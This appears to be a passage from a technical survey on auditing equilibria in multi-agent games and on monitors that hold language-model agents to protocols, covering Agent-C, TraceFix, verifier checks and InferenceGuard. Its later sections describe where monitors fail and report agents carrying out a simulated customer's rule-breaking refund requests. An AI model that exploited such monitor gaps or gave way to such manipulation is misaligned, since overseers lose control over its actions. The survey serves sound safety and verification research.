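A program can check a table that is too long for a person to understand. For an arena with 100 vertices, ten agents and a joint plan with ten memory states, the punishment construction gives a machine with about 1,010 states, so its update table has 101,000 entries. Most of them only record that a certain move is not part of the plan.

The owners can present the same profile much more briefly as a plan, a positional punishment for each possible deviator, and a general rule that if an agent departs from the plan, the others use the punishment for that agent from then on. The plan needs at most 2,000 entries and the punishments at most 1,000. In arenas without chance, Bruyère and Raskin use nearly the same information as a short proof that a given path, which must end in a repeating loop, is the outcome of some equilibrium. For every agent, the proof includes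 a strategy for the others that prevents the agent from profiting by deviating at any of its vertices on the path.

A description can also leave some choices open. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard allow a machine to offer several moves in the same situation, as the written rules of a protocol often do. The auditor checks whether every profile the machine permits is an equilibrium. The method builds two runs side by side, one that follows the machine and one in which a single agent deviates, and looks for a case where the deviator does better in the second. For parity specifications without chance, the check still takes polynomial time.

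Strategy templates go further by replacing tables with local rules. They use three kinds of rule: never take a certain action, take it only finitely often, or take at least one action from a group infinitely often if the token keeps returning to the vertices where these actions are available. For the release example with the hotfix option and the compliance agent, four rules are enough:

- The builder never chooses "quick".
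- The operator chooses "hotfix" only finitely often.
- If the token keeps returning to r, the reviewer approves infinitely often.
- If the token keeps returning to d, the operator chooses "deploy" infinitely often.

Every profile that follows these rules gives all four agents payoff 1 and is therefore an equilibrium. A person can see why each rule is there, and the agents can still send back a few changes or use a few hotfixes. But only a violation of the first rule can show up in a finite log. An auditor who wants to monitor hotfixes would need a stricter rule, such as a limit of three hotfixes.

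*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to success probabilities below one. Local rules alone are not enough for this, as the paper's example of a factory robot shows. The robot starts at one of two locations with equal probability. From either, it can take a safe path to the factory or a risky one on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. If it must reach the factory with probability at least 0.75, it may take the risky path from one location but not both. Whether the risky path is acceptable at one location therefore depends on what the robot would do at the other.

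The certificates have two parts. The first proves that the strategy keeps the token in a safe region with probability at least λ. The second is a template that ensures success almost surely as long as the token stays there. For the first part, a certificate can assign each vertex a limit on the probability of leaving the region. Checking these limits only requires comparing each vertex with its successors. In the robot example, the certificate could allow a 0.5 probability of leaving at one location and 0 at the other. Such limits exclude some acceptable strategies, but a controller can choose freely within them while the system is running.

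Baier and colleagues study one controller against a hostile environment, not equilibria among several agents. Their approach applies most directly to the all-ones list, because a single controller can represent all the agents in that case. Punishment also has two opposing sides, a coalition and a deviator, so a certificate could in principle describe how the coalition limits the deviator.

### From the tables to the running system

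A successful audit proves that the machines form an equilibrium in the model. It does not prove that the model fits the system or that the agents actually run these machines, and the theory of games on graphs does not provide a way to check either.

Whether the model fits the system depends mainly on the arrows it leaves out. A single observed leak proves that a gate has an arrow to the live vertex, but blocked attempts can't prove that the arrow is missing, however many there are. If a filter blocks 10,000 independent attempts in a row, a leak rate of up to about 0.0003 is still consistent with the data at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With unlimited retries, even that rate would let the builder succeed almost surely. Evidence that an arrow is missing therefore has to come from the system's design, such as access controls that make the move impossible.

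Logs are similarly weak evidence of which machines the agents run. If a strategy is pure, a single move that differs from its table proves that the agent isn't following it. But a normal run never uses the punishment entries, so logs don't show whether an agent would follow them. Suppose the coordinator's software actually always gives the slot to A. As long as A and B accept, its logs look exactly like those of the audited machine, yet A would gain by appealing. An auditor would have to test the coordinator at x with both values of the bit, or inspect its program. Inspection is simplest if the program only interprets the table, which isn't true of an agent driven by a neural network.

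An auditor who can inspect only the supervisor's program can instead check whether the supervisor's specification holds in every equilibrium among the remaining agents. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard study this problem by fixing one agent's machine. For parity specifications without chance, it is coNP-complete, so whenever the answer is no, a short proof exists in the form of an equilibrium in which the supervisor fails. This check does not require the other agents' tables, but the auditor has to assume that those agents will play some equilibrium.

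## Whether the agents would play the safe equilibrium

Even if all the agents play an equilibrium, it may not be a safe one. The release example has six positional equilibria. In one, all three agents succeed. In three, no outage occurs, but the builder gets no lasting stream of releases. In the last two, the builder works quickly, and the probability of an outage is 0.1 in one and 1 in the other. The definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to expect a safe one over an unsafe one, which game theorists call the problem of equilibrium selection.

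### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Rational verification is the study of which properties a system has when its agents play an equilibrium. An analyst can ask whether a property holds almost surely in at least one equilibrium or in every one. In the release example, "no outage ever occurs" holds in some equilibria but not in all.

Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues (2021), in *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, give a simple probabilistic example. A sender must transmit several blocks of data to a receiver over a noisy network. A block can get through only while both are communicating, and even then the network loses it with a fixed probability. Any gap forces them to start again. If both communicate with positive probability at every stage, the transmission almost surely succeeds. But both always staying idle is also an equilibrium, because neither can achieve anything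 by communicating alone.

The second example has no bad equilibrium. Several servers send each other messages that may get lost, and each server must read a message when its inbox is full. A sender can repeat a message until it knows the recipient has read it, so the sender doesn't depend on the others choosing a favourable equilibrium.

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that each agent cares only about whether its goal holds with probability one, as the extreme pessimists do. If the goals are temporal-logic formulas, both the "some" and the "every" question are 2EXPTIME-complete, which means they take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Checking a single such formula on an MDP is just as hard, so the difficulty comes from the formulas and not from the number of agents with different goals. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool that decides both questions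 for systems without chance.

If the agents maximise their probability of success, the question of whether some equilibrium satisfies a given property is undecidable. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* for pure strategies with only three agents, where the property can be any temporal-logic formula and need not be an agent's own goal. They also report problems in the proof by Das and colleagues that five agents are enough for undecidability. With a polynomial limit on memory, the question is in PSPACE.

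Whether a given agent succeeds almost surely in every equilibrium is also undecidable. This follows from Ummels and Wojtczak's construction, in which a first agent either leaves with payoff 1 or starts the simulation of a two-counter machine. We add an observer that owns no vertices and succeeds exactly when the designated agent fails. If the machine runs forever, there is an equilibrium in which the first agent starts the simulation and the designated agent succeeds, so the observer fails. If the machine halts, the first agent leaves in every equilibrium, and the observer always succeeds. An algorithm that could decide whether the observer succeeds almost surely in every equilibrium would therefore solve the halting problem.

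An auditor who can inspect only the supervisor's program also faces the "every" question. Brice calls the agent whose machine is fixed the leader, and gives a self-driving car as an example. If the car had to be safe even when all other drivers conspired to kill its passenger, its best strategy would be to stay in the garage. A more useful question is whether the car is safe when the other drivers pursue their own goals.

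The leader's machine may leave some choices open. Brice assigns these choices to an additional agent, the demon, whose payoff is always 0. The demon is therefore indifferent between its options, so the equilibrium condition rules none of them out and the check covers every strategy the machine permits.

### Threats that hurt the agent making them

In the worst equilibrium of the release example, the reviewer gains nothing by approving the quick builder's changes, because the operator would deploy them and an outage would still follow. But if a change did reach the operator, the operator could ensure its own success by waiting, so its plan to deploy is a threat it would have no reason to carry out.

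A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. Its strategies form a Nash equilibrium for the rest of the run after every possible history, including histories that they never produce. Of the six equilibria in the release example, only the one with the operator's threat fails this condition.

Other punishments are credible. An operator that blocks an unreviewed change also protects its own specification. The coordinator in the deployment-slot example has already failed its own specification when it must decide who gets the slot, so it loses nothing by punishing. Ummels and Wojtczak's theorem does not guarantee credible punishments in general, because the punishing agents in its proof ignore their own goals.

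A small example from the thesis illustrates Brice's method for finding subgame-perfect equilibria. Two agents decide in turn whether to sign a document, and both earn money only if both sign. If each plans never to sign, neither gains by signing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because once the first agent has signed, the second gains by signing too.

The method gives each vertex a requirement, which is the lowest payoff its owner would accept there, and raises these requirements in rounds:

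1. At first, nobody requires anything, so each agent can count only on what it can secure when the other does its worst. This is 1 for the second signer, which can simply sign, and 0 for the first, because the second might refuse.
2. From then on, agents may punish only in ways that meet their own requirements. Refusing would leave the second signer below 1, so the first signer can now count on its signature. The first signer's requirement rises to 1.

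Further rounds don't change the requirements. A subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce a run exactly when that run meets the final requirements at all its vertices. Here, the only such run is the one in which both sign.

Brice proves that, in games without chance and with parity specifications, deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium has payoffs in given ranges is NP-complete. For reachability and safety specifications, the problem is PSPACE-complete for pure strategies, as Alluwaym and colleagues recall, whereas the same problem for Nash equilibria is NP-complete. With chance, the problem is undecidable.

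An auditor who has the agents' machines can still check for subgame perfection in games with chance. The audit for a Nash equilibrium compares each agent's payoff with its best payoff from deviating, only at the start. With parity specifications, the auditor can make the same comparison at every pair of vertex and memory state that some sequence of moves can reach. If no agent can gain by deviating at any of these pairs, the profile is subgame-perfect. The one-bit profile for the deployment slot passes this stricter audit.

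### The temptation of chaos

Checking whether a property holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce a misleading "yes" if no such equilibrium exists. One always exists for omega-regular specifications in arenas without chance, but there may be none when agents want a high long-run average reward.

In a retelling of Brice's example, two agents, A and B, pass a task back and forth. As long as they keep passing it, A earns 0 per step and B earns 3. If A does the task, both earn 1 per step from then on, and if B does it, both earn 2.

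If A plans to do the task at some point, B prefers to do it first, because B then gets 2 rather than 1. A therefore prefers to wait for B. But if A plans never to do the task, B keeps passing it back to earn 3. That leaves A with 0, so A prefers to do the task. No plan is stable, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

If we add a supervisor that controls nothing and always earns 0, the claim that it earns more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium is true only because the game has no such equilibrium. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos, because a leader's strategy counts as good if it leaves the other agents without a rational response. A leader with unlimited memory can do this deliberately by giving another agent a larger reward the longer it waits, provided it eventually stops waiting.

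Brice's remedy is to check the responses closest to being rational. The analyst finds the smallest ε for which some profile lets no agent gain more than ε by deviating after any history, then checks the property in all such profiles. In the example, the smallest ε is 1, and the supervisor fails the check, as it should. For long-run average rewards, this check is P^NP-complete, so it takes polynomial time with a solver for NP problems.

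The table gives Brice's results on whether, in arenas without chance, the leader's payoff exceeds a threshold in every equilibrium among the other agents. In an energy game, each agent must keep a resource such as a battery from running out.

| Agents' goals | Every Nash equilibrium | Every subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Parity specifications | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Long-run average reward | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
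| Discounted reward | a search can confirm every "yes"; not known to be decidable | a search can confirm every "yes"; not known to be decidable |
| Energy | undecidable, but a search can confirm every "no" | undecidable, and no search can confirm every "yes" |

### Harm that costs nothing

One of the subgame-perfect equilibria in the release example still carries a 0.1 risk of an outage. In this equilibrium, the operator waits at d forever, so the builder gets no releases whether it works carefully or quickly. The builder therefore has no reason to avoid the risk, and it works quickly.

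The problem gets worse if the builder wants infinitely many quick changes instead of infinitely many releases. Each quick change causes an outage with probability 0.1, so this goal has probability 0 under every profile, and the builder's value is 0 everywhere. If the builder works carefully, the reviewer approves and the operator deploys, the payoffs are 0, 1, 1. This profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and its payoff list passes the test for binary lists.

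But the builder could switch to working quickly without lowering its payoff. If the others kept to their strategies, an outage would occur with probability one. The operator could limit the risk to 0.1 by waiting forever after the first quick change, but no punishment could deter the builder, because its payoff cannot fall below 0. The original builder had a reason to work carefully, since an outage would end its releases.

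The specification may also leave out a real incentive. A builder that values each quick change separately would gain by switching, because it can expect to make ten before an outage. The model doesn't count this gain because the builder's goal there is to make infinitely many quick changes, so making ten is worth no more than making none.

An older concept, secure equilibrium, assumes that each agent first maximises its own payoff and then, among equally good options, prefers those that leave the others worse off. The profile with payoffs 0, 1, 1 is not a secure equilibrium, because the builder can harm the others without lowering its own payoff.

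### Groups that deviate together

A side deal could exploit a similar weakness in the deployment-slot equilibrium. If A appeals, the coordinator punishes it by giving the slot to B. A's payoff stays at 0, B's rises from 0 to 1, and the coordinator's falls from 1 to 0. If B's owner pays A's owner for the appeal, both owners gain, although the model does not include such payments.

In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group can deviate profitably. As Brice notes, some definitions of "profitably" require only that one member gains, while others also require that no member loses. The deal between A and B is profitable in both senses, since B gains and A's payoff stays the same.

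Gutierrez and colleagues study group deviations in games with chance using the core, which is the set of profiles that no group can overturn. A group can overturn a profile if none of its members currently succeeds with probability one and they have a joint strategy that makes them all succeed with probability one, whatever the other agents do. Deciding whether a property holds in some or in every profile in the core is 2EXPTIME-complete for temporal-logic goals, as it is for Nash equilibria.

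The core excludes the bad equilibrium of the sender and the receiver, because both succeed if they both start communicating. In the release example with the original builder, it excludes every profile with any risk of an outage. No agent succeeds with probability one under such a profile, but all three would if they switched together to careful work, approval and deployment.

The core does not help when the builder wants infinitely many quick changes. This builder can never achieve its goal, so it never joins a group that overturns a profile. Without the builder, the reviewer and the operator cannot rule out an outage.

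These results assume a finite arena. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (2023) studies games in which agents communicate over channels that can hold any number of messages and can lose them. Verification with the core in these games is undecidable for almost-sure temporal-logic goals in general, but decidable for a class that includes almost-sure safety and reachability.

### Strong secure equilibrium

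Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, combine protection against groups with protection against costless harm. A profile is a strong secure equilibrium if no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. In symbols, write *u*ᵢ for agent *i*'s payoff. No group *C* may have a joint strategy τ such that

*u*ᵢ(σ₋C, τ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σ) for every *i* in *C*, and *u*ⱼ(σ₋C, τ) < *u*ⱼ(σ) for some *j* outside *C*.

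The motivating problem is fair exchange. When two parties swap items once, whoever sends last can keep the other's item and send nothing. The usual solution is a trusted third party that forces the cheating party to deliver. Without such a third party, no protocol meets the usual definition of fairness.

Brice and colleagues show how rational agents might manage without one. Alice, Bob and Charlie each have infinitely many items to send to the other two, and each acts as the intermediary when the others trade. Suppose Charlie helps Alice cheat Bob, and Bob responds by never trading with either of them again. Alice has gained an item and may be satisfied, but Charlie has cheated nobody and has lost all future trade with Bob, so a rational Charlie refuses to help.

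To model this, they count an agent as wronged if someone cheats it, or if it can no longer trade and has not cheated anyone. Each agent's specification is that it is never wronged. They call a protocol safe if no group can wrong an outsider unless one of its own members is also wronged. They prove that a protocol is safe exactly when every way of carrying it out is a strong secure equilibrium in which every agent has payoff 1.

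The requirement that the payoff be 1 is essential. The table shows how the concepts apply to the six Nash equilibria of the release example with the original builder.

| Builder, reviewer, operator | Payoffs | Subgame-perfect? | In the core? | Strong secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful, approves, deploys | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no, the operator can wait forever |
| careful, approves, waits | 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no, the builder can work quickly |
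| careful, sends back, deploys | 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no, the builder can work quickly |
| careful, sends back, waits | 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no, the builder can work quickly |
| quick, approves, waits | 0, 0.9, 0.9 | yes | no | yes |
| quick, sends back, deploys | 0, 0, 0 | no | no | yes |

Only the two profiles with a risk of an outage are strong secure equilibria. In the last row, every agent has already failed, so none can be harmed further. In the row above it, the builder is already doing all the damage it can. A strong secure equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, because any profile in which all agents fail qualifies.

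No profile with payoffs 1, 1, 1 is a strong secure equilibrium in this arena, because nobody can punish an operator that waits at d forever. The owners could change this by also requiring infinitely many releases in the reviewer's and the operator's specifications. All three agents would then succeed on exactly the same runs, so none could harm another without harming itself. Brice describes a general form of this method, in which a trusted agent counts as harmed whenever any other agent is. The method works only if the operator's program actually pursues the extended goal.

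A fully untrusted agent is one that always succeeds, so it can join any attack without lowering its payoff. The same is true of the builder that wants infinitely many quick changes, because it always fails and its payoff cannot fall any further.

In games without chance, deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with a given payoff list exists is PSPACE-complete for parity specifications and EXPTIME-complete if each specification comes as a separate automaton. The algorithm uses a game between a prover and a challenger. At each step, the prover proposes a move. The challenger either accepts it or makes a different move for the agent who owns the vertex and adds that agent to a list of deviators. If nobody deviates, the prover has to achieve the required payoffs. Otherwise, the challenger wins if some agent ends up below its required payoff but no deviator does. The list of deviators can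 only grow, so the algorithm can solve the game for one such list at a time and needs only polynomial memory.

Checking a given profile is also harder than checking for a Nash equilibrium. If one machine describes the whole profile, the check is coNP-complete for parity specifications without chance, while the Nash check takes polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of possible groups. Ten agents can form 1,022, not counting the empty group and the group of all ten. The check is practical for a small, fixed number of agents.

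Brice and colleagues prove these results only for arenas without chance. But if a profile is written out and gives every agent payoff 1, an auditor can check it even in arenas with chance. The auditor fixes the outsiders' machines, treats the group as the single controller of an MDP, and checks whether this controller can keep every member's success certain while some outsider fails with positive probability. Gutierrez and colleagues use a polynomial-time method for combined conditions of this kind, which the auditor can apply to one group after another.

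### If a designer installs the strategies

A designer who writes all the agents' programs can choose which equilibrium they play, because the agents will run whatever profile the designer installs. For example, if the designer programs both the sender and the receiver to communicate, the data almost surely arrives, and neither owner gains by changing only their own program. If nobody can ever change the programs, the profile need not be an equilibrium, as long as it meets the specifications.

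Stability matters when the owners can replace their agents' programs later, and so do group deviations and harm that loses the deviating owner nothing. The owner of the builder that wants infinitely many quick changes can install "quick" without losing anything, and the owners of A and B can arrange their side deal. Equilibrium selection also becomes a problem again if several agents restart or retrain at once. If the sender and the receiver both come back idle, neither gains by communicating first. Whether trained agents would still return to a good equilibrium is an empirical question.

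Often a designer controls only one agent, such as the supervisor, and needs a strategy for it that guarantees its specification in every equilibrium among the others. This problem is called rational synthesis. For parity specifications without chance, Brice reports that it is PSPACE-hard and solvable in exponential time for Nash equilibria. For subgame-perfect equilibria, the best known algorithm takes doubly exponential time.

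A simpler approach, where possible, is to give the designer's agent enough control for its safety specification to have value 1, as in the server example without the "leave" arrows. If the designer installs an optimal strategy for that agent, the specification holds with probability one even if the others collude, act out of spite or play no equilibrium. This is also true in arenas with chance. In the release example, the designer could remove the "quick" arrow or let the reviewer refuse quick work before it starts. The builder's releases would still depend on the other agents' cooperation, so the designer would still need an equilibrium for the releases.

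## Language-model agents held to a protocol

A language-model agent reads a text containing its instructions and what has happened so far, then writes its next action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. The conversion gives every token a positive probability, so every tool call the agent could write also has a positive probability, including the forbidden ones. In the arena, such an agent randomises over all the arrows at each of its vertices.

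### Rare violations in a long run

Suppose that an agent violates its rule with probability at least ε at each step, whatever has happened before. Then

Pr(no violation in *n* steps) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this bound is 0.37 after a million steps and 0.00005 after ten million. A hundred agents making 10,000 tool calls each take a million steps daily if they make those calls every day. Better training can lower ε, but for any fixed positive ε the bound tends to zero, so over an endless run the safety specification fails with probability one.

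A fixed ε exists as long as the model doesn't change. The model can read only a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and there is a smallest probability *p* that it gives any token. A forbidden call of 20 tokens therefore has probability at least *p*²⁰ whenever the agent can make a call. That bound may be too small to matter in practice, but measured violation rates are far higher. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, which gives the others probability zero. But the excluded tokens depend on the preceding text, so this does not rule out a particular action in every context.

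In the release example, a builder that picks "quick" once in a million rounds lowers all three agents' payoffs from 1 to 0. Slips also trigger the permanent punishments in Ummels and Wojtczak's proof, even though they are unintended. If an agent keeps slipping with probability at least ε, the others almost surely abandon the plan eventually.

### Greedy decoding

The obvious remedy is greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, in which the model always takes the token with the highest score. This is a pure strategy in theory, but the same text can still lead to different actions in practice.

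*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why the same request can produce different text. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a token's score. Servers process several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. If two tokens have almost the same score, the change can reverse their ranking. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the batch that a request lands in varies. After one token has changed, the rest of the text can change as well.

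*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a fixed prompt through the model Qwen3-8B in five different batches. Four outputs were identical, and the fifth differed from token 58 onwards. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of a coding agent on the same task and found that they first differed at a median of token 5 with ordinary sampling and token 56 with greedy decoding. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) switched between two common 16-bit number formats on the same hardware, which changed the output for between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

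An owner can remove this variation by accepting slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program whose results do not depend on the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. With such a program and greedy decoding, the agent plays a pure strategy.

The strategy is even finite-state, since *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that a language model is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. Each state is a possible content of the model's context window, the text it can read at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such texts. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that most of them are not meaningful language, and estimates the number of meaningful ones from how many words can plausibly follow each word. If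 about ten can, roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁴ texts remain, so a table of the strategy would still be too large for any auditor to check.

A small table might still describe the model's behaviour if the model always made the same move in situations the table does not distinguish. Tool outputs make this unlikely. In the release example, the reviewer learns from one bit whether a change was careful. A language-model reviewer also reads the code, the test log and the time of day, so it may decide differently on two careful changes with different logs. Even a deterministic model can therefore look random to an auditor who tracks only the vertex and the bit.

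### Removing the forbidden arrow

Owners can keep the model and put a monitor between it and its tools. The monitor is an ordinary program that carries out a proposed action only if a rule allows it. The model may still propose forbidden actions, but the monitor blocks them, which removes the corresponding arrows from the arena.

If a monitor deletes "quick" in the release example, the reviewer's and the operator's values at s rise from 0 to 1, so their safety no longer depends on anyone's incentives.

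With the dangerous arrow gone, sampling can even help. Suppose all three agents take each of their remaining arrows with probability at least ε. The reviewer keeps approving and the operator keeps deploying, at irregular intervals, so releases almost surely continue forever and all three payoffs are 1. But with the same sampling, the compliance agent that allows only finitely many hotfixes fails its specification, because an operator that can always choose a hotfix will almost surely choose infinitely many. To prevent this, the monitor would have to enforce a fixed limit on hotfixes.

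Deleting arrows can also destroy an equilibrium. In the deployment-slot example, the coordinator deters appeals by giving the slot to the agent that did not appeal. Suppose a monitor enforces a rule that seems reasonable, that only an agent that has appealed may receive the slot. The coordinator can no longer punish A for appealing, so A appeals and gets the slot, and the coordinator fails in every equilibrium. Owners who rely on both monitors and incentives should therefore test the payoff list again on the reduced arena.

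A monitor removes an arrow from the arena only if it always blocks the action. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested a weaker arrangement on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks with written company policies. A language model proposed each action, and the same model, with different instructions, checked it. On the retail tasks, the checker caught 94.1 per cent of the forbidden actions proposed by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. After three rejections in a row, the program carried out the last proposal anyway, which happened in 28 of 1,980 episodes. The forbidden arrow therefore stays in the arena with a lower probability, as it does with the filter that lets through 1 per cent of unreviewed changes.

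Catching most violations also did little to help the agents complete their tasks. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5 per cent both correctly and without a violation, because they rarely found a permitted way to continue after a rejection.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method meant to make a single reply safe with probability one. Each reply starts with a safety budget, which a cost function reduces for harmful content as the text grows. In the theory, a reply that exhausts its budget has infinite cost. Any positive probability of such a reply would make the average cost infinite, so a strategy with finite average cost must be safe with probability one.

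The working program only approximates this. It replaces the infinite cost with a large finite penalty, uses a small trained network to predict whether an unfinished reply will stay within its budget, and chooses among a limited number of sampled continuations, which may all be unsafe. On a public set of safety prompts, 91.04 per cent of replies were safe with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100 per cent with Beaver-7B-v3, which has such training. Even 3,400 safe replies out of 3,400 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.09 per cent. The theorem also covers only what the cost function scores as harmful, and in the experiments the cost function was a language model.

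### Agent-C

A program can check tool calls more reliably than free text, because each call has a name and a fixed list of arguments. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure in Agent-C, a monitor for rules about the order of calls.

Developers write Agent-C's rules in a small language with operators such as "before" and "after". One rule for a shop lets the agent read an order only after it has successfully looked up a customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. Another allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Checking the second rule requires information that may not appear in the conversation, so Agent-C can also read the shop's database.

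Agent-C keeps a record of all calls and their results, and handles each new proposal as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make such a formula true, tests whether some continuation of the record satisfies every rule.
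4. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

If the attempts run out, Agent-C makes a harmless call that only records an error, so the agent always has a permitted move. It also discards a call if the solver reaches no answer within two minutes. Both choices prevent the forbidden transition, unlike the program that accepted the last proposal after three rejections.

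With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request a whole new answer. Both versions enforce the rules, but the first discards less text. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, the first version averaged 18 rejected tokens per call to the model, compared with 257 for the second.

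Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C allows. This guarantee is all an owner needs for "before" rules, because whether a call is allowed under them depends only on the past.

An "after" rule is harder to guarantee. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens. The solver allows the agent to open a file because closing it later is possible, but nothing forces the model to close it. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, and the theorem about complete sessions covers only those that end normally. The solver's test is also more lenient than step 1 of the all-ones algorithm. The solver allows an action if it has one good continuation, even if a tool failure could prevent it, while step 1 deletes a chance vertex if any of its arrows leads to a violation.

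Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and utility, the share it completed without breaking a rule. With Agent-C, conformance was 100 per cent in every test. The table gives the other results for three of the five models.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
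|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Utility could rise because a task with a violation counts as a failure, and Agent-C lets the model try again before the violation happens. However, with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, an earlier monitor called AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C, at 38.7 per cent, but its conformance was only 79.3 per cent.

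In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated customer tried to make the agent break the rules, for example by demanding a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of these tasks (29 per cent) without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C increased the average time Qwen3-32B took per task, across the ordinary retail and airline tasks, from 333 seconds to 480.

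Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to the claim that monitors of this kind achieve 100 per cent conformance, because it rests on two studies in narrow settings. The figure is weak as a statistical estimate. The proof is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the number of tasks, though it assumes that the program has no errors and that the rules match the written policy.

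### Several agents and shared tools

The proof also assumes that no other process changes the data that Agent-C reads, and a second agent can violate this assumption. Suppose a rule forbids refunding an order twice. Two agents check the same order, find no refund, and each issue one. The order is refunded twice, even though each agent's monitor made a correct decision based on the data it read.

A lock on the order can prevent this if each agent holds it from the check until the payment is complete. The agents then take turns again, as the arena requires. But locks can cause deadlock. If one agent holds the order's lock and waits for the account's, while another holds the account's and waits for the order's, neither can continue.

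*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such problems before the agents start. A language model reads a task description and lists the agents, the locks and the channels through which the agents may send messages. It then writes each agent a short program that covers only coordination, such as taking a lock or waiting for a message. If an agent has to make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft or ask for revisions, the program contains both options.

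A model checker called TLC then explores every order in which the agents might act and every option they might choose, within limits such as three waiting messages per channel. It looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end. If it finds a problem, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, which the language model uses to repair the programs.

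The check doesn't depend on what the agents want. If a protocol passes, no combination of permitted choices within the limits can cause these problems, so nobody needs to show that the agents would play an equilibrium. Xia and colleagues leave out liveness, or guaranteed completion, because a reviewer may have good reasons to keep rejecting drafts.

TraceFix was tested on 48 tasks with up to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The largest had 7.7 million states, and every check finished within a minute. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 concerned deadlocks. In a typical deadlock, a coordinating agent stops after receiving the expected number of messages. Another agent's tool call then fails, so that agent resends its message and waits for a reply that never comes.

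### From the checked protocol to the running agents

When the agents run, each one receives its checked program as part of its written instructions. A monitor rejects any message or lock operation that the protocol's list does not contain. Xia and colleagues compared this design with three others:

- **Instructions only:** the agents have the same instructions and tools, but the monitor does not check operations against the list.
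- **Mediator:** a central program handles all locks and messages for the agents.
- **Chat:** the agents coordinate in a shared chat room without locks.

The table gives the results of 432 runs of each design with GPT-5 mini. In a livelock, agents stay active without making progress.

| Design | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
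| Instructions only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The checked protocols had no deadlocks, yet 8.8 per cent of the monitored runs got stuck because the monitor checks whether an operation is on the list but not whether it comes at the right point in the program. An agent whose instructions require it to take lock 1 before lock 2 can still take them in the opposite order. The agents can therefore make moves that TLC did not check, and these extra moves lead to deadlocks.

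Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's current step. It would then hold a finite-state machine for every agent and delete any coordination move that does not fit that machine. The current step would be the memory state, and the language model would choose only where the program allows more than one option. This would give an auditor coordination tables of a manageable size.

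Stricter control can keep agents from meeting their objectives. The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks but met every objective in fewer than half of its runs. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the agents had no permitted way to work around the failure. A stricter monitor would therefore need protocols that include arrows for such failures.

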